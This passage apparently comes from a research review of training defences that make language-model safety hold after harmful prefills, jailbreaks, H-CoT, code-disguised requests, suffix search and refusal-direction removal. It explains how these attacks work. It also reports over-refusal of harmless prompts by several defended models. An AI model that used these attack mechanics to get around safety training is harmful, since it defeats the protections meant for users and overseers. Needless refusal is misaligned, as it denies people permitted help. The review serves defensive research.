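When the whole trace was replaced, the Llama model gave 93 harmful answers after DAPO and 6 after RECAP, and the Qwen model gave 83 and 11. RECAP's training never included this situation, since the model always wrote some reasoning of its own before answering. But it did reward refusals that came after harmful text in the trace, and that behavior may have carried over.

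In this test the model can't write any reasoning, so its refusals must come from the answer stage. RECAP's near-perfect scores after a partial opening could therefore come partly from answers that ignore the trace. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with their smaller RECAP model, which often gave a safe answer without recognising the harm in its trace. Such a refusal is just as good for a user who sees only the answer, but less welcome to a developer who wants the model's reasoning to guide its behaviour.

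The repeated openings had a small effect on RECAP, whose harmful answers rose from 4 to 6 to 8. Peng and colleagues write that the decline levels off as the rounds increase, which is true of DAPO (65, 93, 95) but not of RECAP, whose numbers are too small to show a trend. The gap between the methods grew from 19.5 to 27.8 points in the second round and did not change in the third, although the paper says it widens with more rounds.

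For both DAPO and RECAP, the scores for two insertions are identical to the Llama model's scores for a replaced trace. Each score is a count out of 313, so the two matches could be a coincidence, but one pair of scores could also have been copied by mistake.

### Jailbreak messages

A jailbreak contains no injected reasoning, so the model has to begin the harmful reasoning itself. RECAP's harmful training prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues did not train on any of the attacks below. They tested the suffix search that Qi and colleagues also used, requests disguised as code in three formats, and requests that software had reworded and placed inside a harmless-looking task. All results are for the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the safety scores, gives the share of DAPO's harmful answers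 that RECAP eliminated.

| Attack | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Harmful answers eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed opening, for comparison | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 94% |
| Disguised as code, format 1 | 29.81 | 63.08 | 84.81 | 59% |
| Disguised as code, format 2 | 21.92 | 57.12 | 81.92 | 58% |
| Disguised as code, format 3 | 16.15 | 51.92 | 78.85 | 56% |
| Reworded and nested | 27.88 | 61.15 | 84.04 | 59% |
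| Suffix search | 30.19 | 70.96 | 88.08 | 59% |

Compared with DAPO, RECAP eliminated almost all harmful answers after a flawed opening and 56% to 59% under each of the five jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the reduction was 58% for this model, 63% for the distilled Qwen and 52% for Qwen3-4B. The training clearly carries over to attacks of a different kind, but with roughly half the effect.

A plausible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that the training helps only when the model notices something wrong after it has begun to comply, and that some attacks are disguised in ways that keep it from noticing.

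Ordinary reinforcement learning also accounts for much of the improvement. Across the five jailbreaks, the average score was about 25 for the untrained model, 61 after DAPO, which trains without flawed openings, and 84 after RECAP. DAPO alone therefore achieved about three fifths of the total gain. After RECAP, the model still gave harmful answers to 21% of requests under the most effective code disguise.

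Qi and colleagues' recovery training for a chat model also helped least against requests disguised as code. A reasoning model may have an advantage here because it can work out what a disguised request means before it answers. In an example from Fortress that Peng and colleagues give, a request about 3D printing hides the name of a firearm accessory behind unusual characters. The model trained with DAPO deciphers the name and keeps trying to help. The RECAP model also roughly deciphers it, but then considers that supplying such designs could be illegal and steers away from doing so. Because the researchers chose the example, it shows how the correction can work but not how often it does.

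The suffix result is hard to interpret because Peng and colleagues don't specify which model they ran the search against. The result is good evidence of robustness if they searched separately against each trained model. If they reused suffixes found on the untrained model, the test was much easier to pass, because a suffix tuned to one set of parameters often works less well on another.

### H-CoT

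Models trained to recover score lowest against H-CoT, an attack that targets the reasoning a model uses to decide whether a request is safe. In the SARA paper, Zhou and colleagues tested H-CoT on the untrained models, on RECAP and SARA, and on three methods that fine-tune models on examples of safe reasoning (STAR-1, SafeChain and SafePath). They also tested a simpler attack that fills the request with 16 examples to set a bad precedent. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

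| Attack | Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | SafeChain | SafePath | RECAP | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed opening | 8B | 87.86 | 88.18 | 80.83 | 81.47 | 99.40 | 97.44 |
| Flawed opening | 14B | 53.67 | 47.28 | 63.58 | 61.66 | 99.04 | 95.85 |
| 16 examples | 8B | 95.50 | 97.50 | 98.50 | 98.00 | 100 | 99.25 |
| 16 examples | 14B | 74.75 | 82.25 | 90.50 | 85.00 | 96.60 | 96.75 |
| H-CoT | 8B | 16 | 14 | 24 | 22 | 50 | 52 |
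| H-CoT | 14B | 16 | 18 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 56 |

RECAP and SARA did far better against H-CoT than the other methods, but the attack still worked on about half of the requests. The same RECAP models gave safe answers to 99% of requests after a flawed opening. All the H-CoT scores are even whole numbers, so the test probably had only 50 requests. On a test of that size, a difference between scores of 50 and 52 is a single answer, and the true rates could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

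These RECAP models were trained much less than those of Peng and colleagues, so longer training might help. Zhou and colleagues also report no H-CoT score for reinforcement learning without flawed openings, so the improvement over the untrained models could come from the openings, the safety reward, or both. SARA's reward for recognising harm in the reasoning gave no clear advantage over RECAP, even though the attack targets that reasoning.

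Fine-tuning on sound examples also prepared models poorly for flawed reasoning. On the 14-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 training lowered the score after a flawed opening from 53.67 to 47.28. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SafeChain and SafePath lowered it by 6 to 7 points.

### Recovery examples on five chat models

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) provides a broader test of Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmful openings followed by refusals. It compares that method with its own defence on five chat models, using six kinds of jailbreak. Three of the attacks (the suffix search, an evolutionary search over prompts, and a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites its request) ran directly against each defended model, so they are adaptive in the strict sense. The table gives the average success rate over all six attacks and the percentage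 of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Attack success, original | with recovery examples | with fail-closed training | XSTest answered, original | with recovery examples | with fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 72 | 30 | 46 |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 98 | 26 | 92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 40.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 98 | 40 | 88 |
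| Gemma-2 9B | 47.5 | 39.6 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 98 | 96 |

On the first three models, recovery examples nearly stopped the attacks, but the models then refused 60% to 74% of the harmless prompts. The original experiment didn't measure this side effect. Conversation quality also fell, with Llama-3's MT-Bench score dropping from 6.4 to 3.8.

On Gemma-2 9B, the recovery examples had little effect on either measure. Coalson and Hong used published versions of the defended models where they existed, so they may have tested the Gemma-2 model that Qi released. They don't explain the weak result.

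Testing Qwen2.5 with only fixed attacks would have missed a major weakness that remained after training on recovery examples. The three attacks that don't adjust to the model succeeded at most 0.8% of the time after training, down from between 7.5% and 61%. But the suffix search, run against the trained model, still succeeded 43% of the time, almost as often as against the original (46%). The other two adaptive searches succeeded 0% and 10% of the time, so adapting an attack to the model doesn't guarantee success.

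### Robustness without practice on bad openings

If recovery practice only partly carries over to jailbreaks, a training method that uses no bad openings might do as well or better. Coalson and Hong note that many models' refusals depend heavily on one direction in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. Activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction. All six jailbreaks weakened the signal along it, by up to 83%, and removing the direction from four chat models sharply raised attack success. They call such models fail-open, because the failure of one part disables the whole defence.

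Their training runs for ten rounds. In round $k$, they find a direction that the model's refusals currently depend on, add it to the list of earlier ones, and train the model to refuse while all $k$ directions are missing. The loss for a harmful request $x$ with refusal $r$, and a harmless request $x'$ with answer $y'$, is

$$-\log\pi_\theta^{(k)}(r\mid x)+\lambda\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<t})\big)$$

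Here $\pi_\theta^{(k)}$ is the model with the $k$ directions removed and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The first term trains the model to find a new way to refuse. The second keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, and $\lambda$, set to 1, balances the two.

The average attack success rate over the five models was 1.6%, compared with 11.1% for recovery examples. A defence called latent adversarial training had a rate of 2.1%, which was not significantly different from 1.6%. On Llama-3, removing all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. When the researchers instead removed only the newest direction in each training round, the final rate was 97%. The evidence for ten independent ways of refusing is still weak, because the last five directions were hardly active on any request.

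The over-refusal comparison favours Coalson and Hong's method for a reason unrelated to its design. Their training data included 200 XSTest prompts, and the 50 test prompts, though different, came from the same benchmark. The recovery-trained models were not trained on XSTest prompts.

Reinforcement learning experiments give more evidence that models can resist flawed openings without training on them. Zhou and colleagues also trained versions of their RECAP models without the openings. When tested with an opening, the 8-billion-parameter version gave safe answers to 99.8% of requests, slightly more than the version trained with openings (99.4%). The 14-billion-parameter version reached 92.7%, compared with 99.0% when trained with openings and 53.7% before training. Peng and colleagues found that training with openings helped much more, by 18 to 20 points on their two main models. Their test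 openings may have been harder to resist because they were longer, at 200 words compared with a little over 100 tokens for Zhou and colleagues.

A method that protects a model against one attack can leave it weaker against another. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences for chat models with public weights. Four of its five attacks edit the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, and the fifth begins the model's answer with an agreeable opening. The paper's own defence makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the direction that weight edits target, and it also trains the model to refuse after agreeable openings. The other defences don't train on such openings.

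The table gives classifier harm scores, from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B and five of the defences. The weight-edit column averages the four edits. Directness is the share of responses that answer the user's question.

| Defence | Harm after an opening | Harm after weight edits | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.605 | 0.987 |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.995 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.833 |
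| Booster | 0.200 | 0.427 | 0.984 |
| ART | 0.302 | 0.363 | 0.966 |
| ReFAT | 0.528 | 0.739 | 0.988 |

Latent adversarial training gave the best protection against openings, although it never trains on them. It pushes the model's activations towards a harmful response and trains the model to resist. This resembles recovery training, but the disturbance is in the activations instead of the text. Some of its low score may come from worse responses, since it had the lowest directness of the six. It gave much weaker protection against weight edits than INSEP did.

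ART and ReFAT train a model to keep refusing after it loses a refusal direction, and both made it much more vulnerable to openings than with no defence. ReFAT raised the harm score fivefold. So neither kind of robustness implies the other. The INSEP result is also weaker evidence for transfer than it looks, because although the harmful requests differ between training and test, both use agreeable openings.

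### Untested attackers and deployed models

No experiment has tested a recovery-trained reasoning model against an attacker who searches for the reasoning prefix most likely to defeat it. In the existing experiments, weaker models wrote the prefixes or a teacher model edited them, in each case without feedback from the defended model. Coalson and Hong's results on Qwen2.5 suggest that this feedback could matter a great deal.

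Weight edits and harmful fine-tuning are the other large gap. An attacker who can write into an open model's trace usually also has the weights and can change them instead. In the INSEP experiments, weight edits did far more damage to the undefended model than an opening did. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model lost much of its protection after harmful fine-tuning. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report testing either attack on their trained reasoning models.

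The experiments also don't include the models that most people use. The largest recovery-trained model has 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues leave larger and closed-source models to future work, citing the cost of training. Peng and colleagues leave languages other than English and models that accept images to future work. The closest evidence on a large developer's training comes from Zhou and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Its reasoning largely withstood the flawed openings, but the tests can't show which part of OpenAI's training made it resistant.

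For commercial services, attacks through the request are the more pressing problem. Anthropic's recent models accept no prefill, so an outsider can't write into their traces directly. But Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced H-CoT, which works through the request, as an attack on commercial reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors. Still, recovery training has much weaker results on attacks through the request than on prefills, which commercial interfaces can simply block.

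Agents are a partial exception, because a hostile web page can put text into their traces even when the service blocks prefills, as Yang and colleagues pointed out. That text would come after the model's own reasoning, and it might concern an action, such as sending a file, instead of a question to answer. RECAP's training prefixes all come at the start of the trace, and its safety tests score written answers, not actions.

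## Whether recovery training makes safety alignment deep

Recovery training appears to make shallow safety alignment deeper. Ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens, so a model has little protection once someone else has written them. Recovery training teaches the model to turn back after a bad opening.

The claim that safety alignment is shallow is well supported for chat models, where Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models token by token. It doesn't explain every failure, because requests disguised as code often succeed against recovery-trained models without a supplied opening. The claim that recovery training changes behaviour has the strongest support. After an unsafe opening, models trained with RECAP almost always answered safely, and did so far more often than models trained with plain reinforcement learning.

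Whether recovery training makes safety alignment deep depends on what "deep" means. It can mean that the model's token probabilities differ from the base model's late in the output, that the model still refuses after a long harmful prefix, that its reasoning is safe as well as its answer, or that its safety survives later fine-tuning. A model can have one of these properties without the others, and experiments have tested some of them much more than others.

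| Training | Late token probabilities | Refusal after a long harmful prefix | Safe reasoning | Survives fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' recovery examples | Changed | Mostly, up to 160 tokens; about half the time at 500 | Chat model, no trace | Partly, on plain requests |
| Backtracking | Not shown | Good on a chat model, weak on a reasoning model | Not shown | Not shown |
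| AdvChain | Not shown | Yes, on prefixes much like its training data | Not shown | Not shown |
| RECAP | Not shown | Yes, even when the prefix replaces the whole trace | Recognised the harm in 58% to 71% of traces | Not shown |
| SARA | Not shown | Yes, after about 100 tokens | Recognised the harm in 75% to 77%, a measure its reward used | Not shown |

A model that refuses after a long prefix must have different token probabilities at that point, so the gaps in the last column matter more than those in the first.

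### Why training leaves later tokens unchanged

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, try to explain why ordinary safety training changes later tokens so little. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of the loss, and each position $t$ in an example contributes a push of size

$$\left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\|_2$$

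They argue that this push weakens as $t$ grows. A later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its signal during backpropagation. An early token also feeds into every later prediction, so the losses at many positions affect how the model handles it.

The main text defines this quantity but reports no measurements of it, and there is a simpler explanation. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit (the score that softmax converts into a probability) is $p-1$. Its magnitude is 0.95 at $p=0.05$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Even base models continue a refusal once it has begun, so the later tokens of a refusal already have high probability and leave almost nothing to learn, whatever their position.

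The two explanations predict different results when the refusal starts at position 100 instead of position 1. If long contexts dilute the signal, training there should work poorly. If the examples are the cause, it should work well, because the first word of the refusal is unexpected at that position. Qi and colleagues' recovery training is essentially this experiment, and it worked well even after 160 harmful tokens. This favours the second explanation, although some dilution could still occur.

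To find where training is incomplete, Bach and colleagues look for base-favoured tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. This is a questionable sign of incomplete training. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ will have such tokens, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on a refusal makes almost every other token base-favoured. Bach and colleagues also counted more of these tokens at the start of harmful answers, where safety training had changed the model most, than later on (45 against 35). Their base model was Llama 3.1 and their aligned model was Llama 3, so some of the difference between the two may have nothing to do with safety.

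Their decoding experiment is more convincing. At each step, the software lowers the score of every token that the base model scores higher than the aligned model does, in proportion to the gap. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model scores "continue" at 5 and "refuse" at 1, while the aligned model scores them at 4 and 3 and so continues. A penalty of twice the gap lowers the aligned model's score for "continue" from 4 to 2, so it refuses instead. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of nine benchmark scores moved by at most 1.2 points, and the ninth fell by 4.7. Ordinary safety training had evidently pushed the model towards refusing after a harmful opening, but too weakly to change the answer.

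Running two models at once takes extra compute, so Bach and colleagues also built the correction into the parameters. They fine-tuned each model to imitate a teacher whose scores exaggerate the effect of safety training (1.2 times the aligned model's scores minus 0.2 times the base model's), and they penalised high scores for the 100 tokens the base model most favoured in harmful answers. With long prefills written for each request, attack success fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did almost as well on Llama-2-7B, at 0.8%, but Bach and colleagues didn't try them on the other models.

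The remedy was much less effective at repairing models that fine-tuning had damaged. On plain harmful requests, the repaired models were almost as safe as before the damage. After a prefill, attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the undamaged model and 69.3% to 73.4% for three other repair methods. The undamaged model followed nearly half of the prefills, so the repair restored a shallow alignment, although Bach and colleagues describe it as deep.

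### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that follows a harmful opening may still detect that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this on models that had received no recovery training. The software that runs a chat model inserts a short marker, called the assistant header, between the user's message and the answer. Safety training ties refusing to this marker because refusals normally come right after it. When the researchers inserted the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, many models refused.

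They built two defences on this. In the first, called rethinking, the software pauses at intervals, copies the model's current state, inserts the header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the answer; otherwise it discards the copy. The second defence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the inserted header. The researchers trained it on harmful and harmless conversations, sampling the activations every 25 tokens, and it classified held-out cases with more than 99.5% accuracy. A probe on the last token the model had written did considerably worse.

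The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Google's Gemma-2 9B refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The second row is the version Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples.

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Recovery examples | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Header, rethinking | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
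| Header, probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the recovery-trained model, which had to produce a refusal phrase within its next 50 tokens while the probe only had to raise a flag, but the gap is still large. Rethinking also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. It refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens, but more than 95% with the header, even after 500 harmful tokens.

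These results suggest that the models had the ability to refuse but didn't use it. The probe is weak evidence for that. Harmful and harmless cases overlap at the start of the answer and become easier to distinguish as it gets longer, so the activations may largely reflect the harmful text already written, which a model with no safety training might represent just as well. Rethinking is better evidence because the model itself writes the refusal. But the header also returns the model to the one position where ordinary safety training works. The method splits one long answer into a series of new starts and leaves the underlying model's alignment as shallow as before.

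*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into scores for words in its vocabulary, to track two signals as the model read a prefill. The refusal signal was tied to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness signal to words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened with each prefilled token. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to the level found in harmless conversations, but the harmfulness signal had not. Once the model began to write, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

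Their defence restores the lost refusal signal while the model runs, without any training. Before the prefill begins, it reads both signals at the assistant header and sets a target

$$z^\star=\rho\,\max(z_{\text{refusal}},\,z_{\text{harm}})$$

where each $z$ counts standard deviations above the average for harmless conversations, and $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. If a request scores 1.2 for refusal and 2.0 for harm, and $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6. Should the prefill drive the refusal signal down to 0.5, the software adds the missing 5.5 back into the activations.

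After 500 harmful tokens, the undefended models gave harmful answers to between 82% and 94% of requests. With J-Anchor, the rate was at most 2.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, and up to 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. A control that pushed the activations in random directions left attack success between 34.5% and 49.5% on three of the models after a short fixed prefill, so the refusal direction matters there. On Gemma 4, the same control cut attack success from 82.7% to 0.3%, so J-Anchor's success on that model is little evidence that the refusal direction in particular matters.

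Yang, Zhao and Li also reran the two header defences and found over-refusal that the original experiments had mostly missed. In the original experiments, Gemma-2 with rethinking refused 6.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In the rerun, four newer models refused 25.6% to 48.0% with rethinking and 4.0% to 12.0% without any defence. The rerun used a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless prompts, which probably explains some of the increase. The rates also depended on the judge, and a second one put them between 11.6% and 20.4%.

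If a model still detects harm as its tendency to refuse fades, recovery training may only need to reconnect the two. That would explain why 256 recovery examples were so effective for Llama-2-7B, and why recovery training helps least when the harm is disguised. The evidence is indirect. Neither study examined the internals of a model trained with RECAP, AdvChain or SARA, and the J-Anchor experiments ran the Qwen models with thinking switched off. Yang, Zhao and Li also point out that information a researcher can read from a model's activations does not necessarily influence what the model does.

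### Whether the reasoning makes the answer safer

Peng and colleagues claim that RECAP changes how a model reasons as well as how it answers. When the model continued from an unsafe opening, 31.1% of first self-reflections came in the first quarter of its own reasoning (excluding the opening), 32.1% in the second, 24.8% in the third and 12.0% in the last. On WildJailbreak, where the model writes its own opening, 74.2% of the RECAP model's traces contained a reflection, against 43.9% for plain DAPO.

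In the paper, self-reflection means that the model revises unsafe or mistaken reasoning partway through. The part that presents these figures gives no rule or judge for detecting it, so it is unclear whether a passing "but wait" would count.

The positions of the reflections show that the model does more than react to the point where the injected text stops. They don't show that it tends to reflect late, since randomly placed reflections would fall after the first quarter 75% of the time. There are also no matching positions for DAPO, so the data can't show whether RECAP changed when the model reflects. Late reflection also has a drawback, because in the 12.0% of cases where it came in the last quarter, the model had already written at least three quarters of its reasoning, possibly including a good deal of harmful planning.

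The WildJailbreak comparison is more informative, but reflection and safety don't match closely there. RECAP models answered at least 88% of requests safely, so at least 14% of their answers were safe without any reflection. For DAPO, that share was at least 29%. A model that recognises the harm in its first sentence has no unsafe reasoning to revise, so a rise in reflection could partly mean that the model starts with unsafe reasoning more often.

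The test in which unsafe text replaced the whole trace makes it unclear how much the reasoning contributes. The distilled Llama trained with RECAP scored almost as well in that test as it did after a partial opening, while the DAPO version scored 9 points lower than it did after a partial opening. The two tests inject different amounts of text, but these results suggest that the DAPO model gained more from being allowed to reason than the RECAP model did.

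*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20B. The study added no recovery training to whatever the developers had given the models, and it supplied no bad openings. A probe trained on a model's activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with 76% to 88% accuracy, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of refusals and answers. A probe given only the identity of the first token did barely better than chance. Most of the decision whether to refuse seems to form while the model finishes reading the request.

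They then cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of the eight are refusals, $4q(1-q)$ measures how undecided the model still is, from 0 when all eight agree to 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. An average of 0.2 would result, for example, if a little over half of the cuts gave eight matching answers and the rest gave seven of one kind and one of the other. Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly completes a course set by its opening. Because the measure compares answers from the same cut, it shows that the first fifth of a trace nearly settles the answer, but not directly that the rest would leave that answer unchanged.

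Turning on thinking left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the four became more willing to answer both, and gpt-oss-20B became more inclined to refuse.

Of Ri and colleagues' results, those on changes of stance within a trace are the most relevant to RECAP's reflections. They had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the switch and 100 from the trace as it stood after. In 71% to 92% of cases the switch made no significant difference to the answers, usually because the outcome was already settled. When a switch did make a significant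 difference, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the sentence leaned.

So a sentence in which the model rejects a harmful plan may have no effect on what it does next, and counting such sentences can't establish that RECAP's reasoning makes its answers safe. RECAP's reflections could well be among the rarer ones that do have an effect, since they follow an opening that steers the model the other way and the answers usually turn out safe. The same test would settle this, by sampling answers from a RECAP model's trace just before and just after each reflection and checking whether the share of refusals jumps.

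Ri and colleagues tested six training methods meant to improve safety reasoning, though not RECAP, AdvChain or SARA. These methods generally reduced harmful answers but increased unnecessary refusals. STAR-1, for instance, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 86.9% to 41.0% on a deliberately difficult set of requests, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. None of the six consistently increased the number of stance changes that affected the answer. Training on a model's own traces reduced these changes, while training on traces from elsewhere left them about the same. RECAP trains a model on its own continuations of openings from another source, so neither result predicts its effect. The study also covers only moderate-sized open models, and larger ones might use their reasoning differently.

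Bach and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with prefills on 384 harmful requests. Their remedy raised the number of safe answers from 15 to 321. The number of safe answers with explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196, even though such reasoning wasn't rewarded. The other 125 safe answers had none, so a good part of the improvement didn't depend on visible reasoning about safety.

### What survives further fine-tuning

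Developers often fine-tune a model again for their own purposes, and a deeply aligned model should stay safe when they do. The evidence on recovery-trained models appears contradictory. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-2-7B stayed much safer than the original after harmless fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. Bach and colleagues found a similar gap after fine-tuning on general instructions, with 4.4% for the recovery-trained model and 21.4% for the original. But in *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 steps of harmless instruction training cut the recovery-trained Gemma-2 9B's refusal rate from 90% to 10%.

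The two favourable results come from plain harmful requests, while the Gemma result comes from requests followed by 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Further fine-tuning may therefore remove the ability to recover while leaving ordinary refusals mostly in place, which would make the newest and deepest part of the alignment the easiest to lose. The comparison can't prove this because the models also differ. In the same Gemma experiments, the probe at the inserted header still flagged more than 99% of 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps of harmless training, so the activations apparently still encoded harmfulness long after the refusals had gone.

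No comparable result exists for RECAP or SARA. A developer who adapts a model trained with either method to a new task would need to repeat the prefill tests afterwards, because the model could respond to plain harmful requests as before even if it had lost its ability to recover.
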